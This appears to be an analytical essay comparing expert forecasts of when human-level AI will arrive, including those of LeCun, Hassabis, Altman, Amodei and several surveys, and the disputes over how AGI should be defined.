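In Delhi, LeCun said that whenever scientists find a new way to build intelligent machines, people claim that a computer will be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years. By his count, they have been wrong "four or five times in the last 70 years".

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took nearly 40 years to come true. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

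This record is a good reason to distrust confidence, including that of the people who build the systems, but it is less useful for working out a probability. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has failed n times out of n and nothing else is known, its chance of succeeding next time is 1/(n + 2). The four or five failures LeCun cites would give LLMs a chance of about one in six or one in seven, which is low but far from zero. This calculation also assumes that Simon's programs and today's models are equally promising, which they aren't.

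The record of failed predictions would also look the same if human-level AI were going to arrive next year. Mathematicians had a similar record with the Riemann hypothesis. For well over a century, every claimed proof was wrong or incomplete, so anyone who bet against the next one would have won each time until November 2026. Checking the proof settled the matter. With LLMs, too, it makes more sense to examine what they can and can't do than to count past mistakes.

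LeCun's argument also applies to his own programme. World models are a new way to build intelligent machines, and in Davos in January 2026 he called them "the next AI revolution". He is more careful than Simon about the date, but someone who distrusts enthusiasm for every new method has to distrust his too.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress recently. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. The best model reached 50% in June 2022, close to the forecast for 2025. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. AI has improved especially quickly in mathematics, so these errors don't show that forecasts about household robots are also too slow.

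### Hassabis, Altman and Amodei

Hassabis spoke at the same Delhi symposium as LeCun and said that AGI was "on the horizon". DQIndia reports that he also named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency across tasks as gaps. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a month earlier in Davos he said today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI, put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50%, and in another talk gave a range of five to ten years. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. The gaps he named then included long-term memory, reasoning, and learning from a few examples.

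That is close to LeCun's list, apart from the physical world. The estimate of five to ten years from January 2026 also overlaps with LeCun's "possibly within the next decade". They disagree more about whether to start from today's large models.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects much faster progress. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Altman suggested at the summit, shortly before LeCun's conversation with Shakil, that early versions of superintelligence could emerge within a few years. Kahn says that Altman thinks we are already starting to move past AGI. In a February 2025 essay, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each tenfold increase in resources brings roughly the same improvement. That relationship alone doesn't show where human level lies or whether all abilities improve together.

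Altman and LeCun were once closer on timelines. When Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, LeCun replied that this meant six to nine years and that they didn't disagree, although he thought it could take much longer. Altman made predictions that are easier to check in June 2025, when he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find new insights and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. The first prediction has come true in mathematics, but LeCun would doubt the second, at least if the tasks include ordinary housework.

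Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the boldest forecasts. Kahn reports him saying in Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. On stage he was a little more cautious about software, saying that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or maybe all of what engineers do. Under either version, the software forecast should come true by January 2027. LeCun expects more gradual change. In Delhi he cited economists who think AI will add about 0.6% a year to productivity, or roughly 6% over ten years.

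Amodei expects fast progress mainly because AI can help build better AI. If models write the code and run the experiments for the next generation, that generation arrives sooner and helps even more. LeCun expects "continuous progress", with no single discovery and no moment when the economy takes off, and he warns of obstacles that nobody has noticed yet. So far, models can do the engineering in AI research but have struggled to come up with better methods, so the results give some support to both views.

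The disagreement about dates also affects how much people worry, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 sees far less time to make it safe than someone who expects it in 2045. Forlini describes a viral post in which Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI, claimed that employees there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" in the same interview.

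### Other doubters

Many other researchers share LeCun's doubts. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the results of 2026, and its question covered only scaling. Adding a new kind of memory to an LLM goes beyond scaling, so someone could agree with the 76% and still expect an LLM to be at the centre of the first human-level system.

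Some doubters have estimated when human-level AI will arrive. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start his own company, said in November 2025 that a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away. He thought the field needed new ideas because today's models generalise much worse than people. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away. He complained, much as LeCun does, that the models can't keep learning.

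Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, rejects the question. In an interview with Libération, he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He says people started with "AI", moved on to "AGI" when that was no longer enough, and now say "superintelligence". He prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. LeCun has "no doubt" that superintelligence will come, which puts him closer to Altman than to Jordan.

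Marcus argued after the Riemann proof that AGI couldn't have arrived, because Claude had needed a mathematician, Alpöge, to guide it. That is a strange standard for human-level AI, since nearly all human mathematicians would have needed far more than guidance to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the best ones often work with collaborators. Neither the proof nor Alpöge's help shows whether AGI has arrived.

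### What the surveys ask

Lee (2026) compares three recent forecasts in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the 'AGI 2027' Prediction Be Graded?") and finds that they are about different things.

The prediction in the title is from the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October 2026. The report grades its predictions each year. Of the ten it made in 2025, two came true, five partly came true and three failed. It counts a prediction with several conditions as successful only if all of them are met. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions, because the report doesn't define AGI.

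In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected an "automated coder", an AI that can do an AI lab's programming in place of its staff, in 2028. The median forecast for AGI from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and experienced forecasters, was 2050. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times what a person costs.

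An older survey shows how much a question's wording matters, even when the same people answer. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about two events that sound almost identical. In one, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and in the other, they could do the same for every occupation.

| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Date |
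|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI does an AI lab's programming | 2028 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AI has every cognitive ability people have | 2031 to 2036 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | AI beats top specialists at 90% of non-physical work | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
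| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The researchers expected machines to be able to do every task 69 years before they could do every occupation, even though occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Their date for tasks was 2047, while in a similar survey a year earlier it was 2060. Such unstable dates are better evidence of how uncertain researchers are than of when machines will reach either point.

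LEAP's median forecast is later than LeCun's more hopeful remarks suggest, so his view of the timing isn't extreme. But LEAP closed its survey on 11 May, before OpenAI's manuscripts and the Riemann proof, and its members may have changed their minds since. The *State of AI Report* came out after the manuscripts, but it gives only one team's view.

The expected date of human-level AI depends heavily on whether the definition includes physical work. Suppose everyone agreed that AI would master office work in 2030, driving anywhere in 2035 and housework in 2040. Human-level AI would then arrive in 2030 by a definition like LEAP's, which leaves out physical work, and in 2040 by one that includes LeCun's examples. Adding abilities to a definition can only delay the date. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires the AI to assemble a model car as well as pass a long conversational test.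 The forecasters' median date was about 50 years away in 2020, but by late 2024 it was 2031.

In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, who like LeCun teaches machine learning at New York University, argued that AI had already passed a common-sense notion of AGI for problems that people can solve on paper. LeCun replied with examples involving cars, robots and cats, none of which are problems on paper. The two barely disagree about what AI can do, but they differ over whether it makes sense to call a system generally intelligent when it can't do a physical task such as clearing a table.

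### Whether human intelligence is general

LeCun objects to the word "general". He argues that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. In December 2025, after LeCun said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence, Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people invented chess and airliners although their brains evolved for neither.

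LeCun answered with a calculation that treats a visual task as a rule giving a yes or a no for every possible pattern of signals from the eye. With n signals that are each on or off, there are 2^n patterns and therefore 2^(2^n) rules. Three signals give eight patterns and 256 rules, while the million fibres of an optic nerve give 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. He estimates that a brain has 10^14 connections and allows 32 bits to describe each, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways to wire one. Even if every wiring computed a different rule, brains could compute only a tiny share of the rules. With just 52 signals, the rules already outnumber the possible wirings.

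The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of those rules are random lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would want to learn. No computer that anyone could build would pass this test, so by LeCun's standard nothing is general. By Hassabis's standard, even a home computer from the 1980s is general, because with unlimited time and memory it can run any program, including one that learns. Neither standard helps to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, which depends on what a system can learn with a realistic amount of time and data. LeCun said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

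He has a better reason for disliking the term. If human intelligence is a particular mixture of strengths and weaknesses, machines won't match it all at once. They will be far ahead in some abilities while still behind in others, as they are now. In Delhi he said human-level AI is "not going to be an event".

That makes his own forecasts hard to score too, because nobody can say whether an event came late if it has no particular date. Hassabis at least sets a demanding condition, which is that AGI must have the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, including the ability to propose important conjectures as well as prove other people's. LeCun could be more precise than any of them, since he already names the tasks. He would only have to give the year by which he expects a robot to fill a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen at the first attempt, and say whether a robot that uses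 a language model would count.
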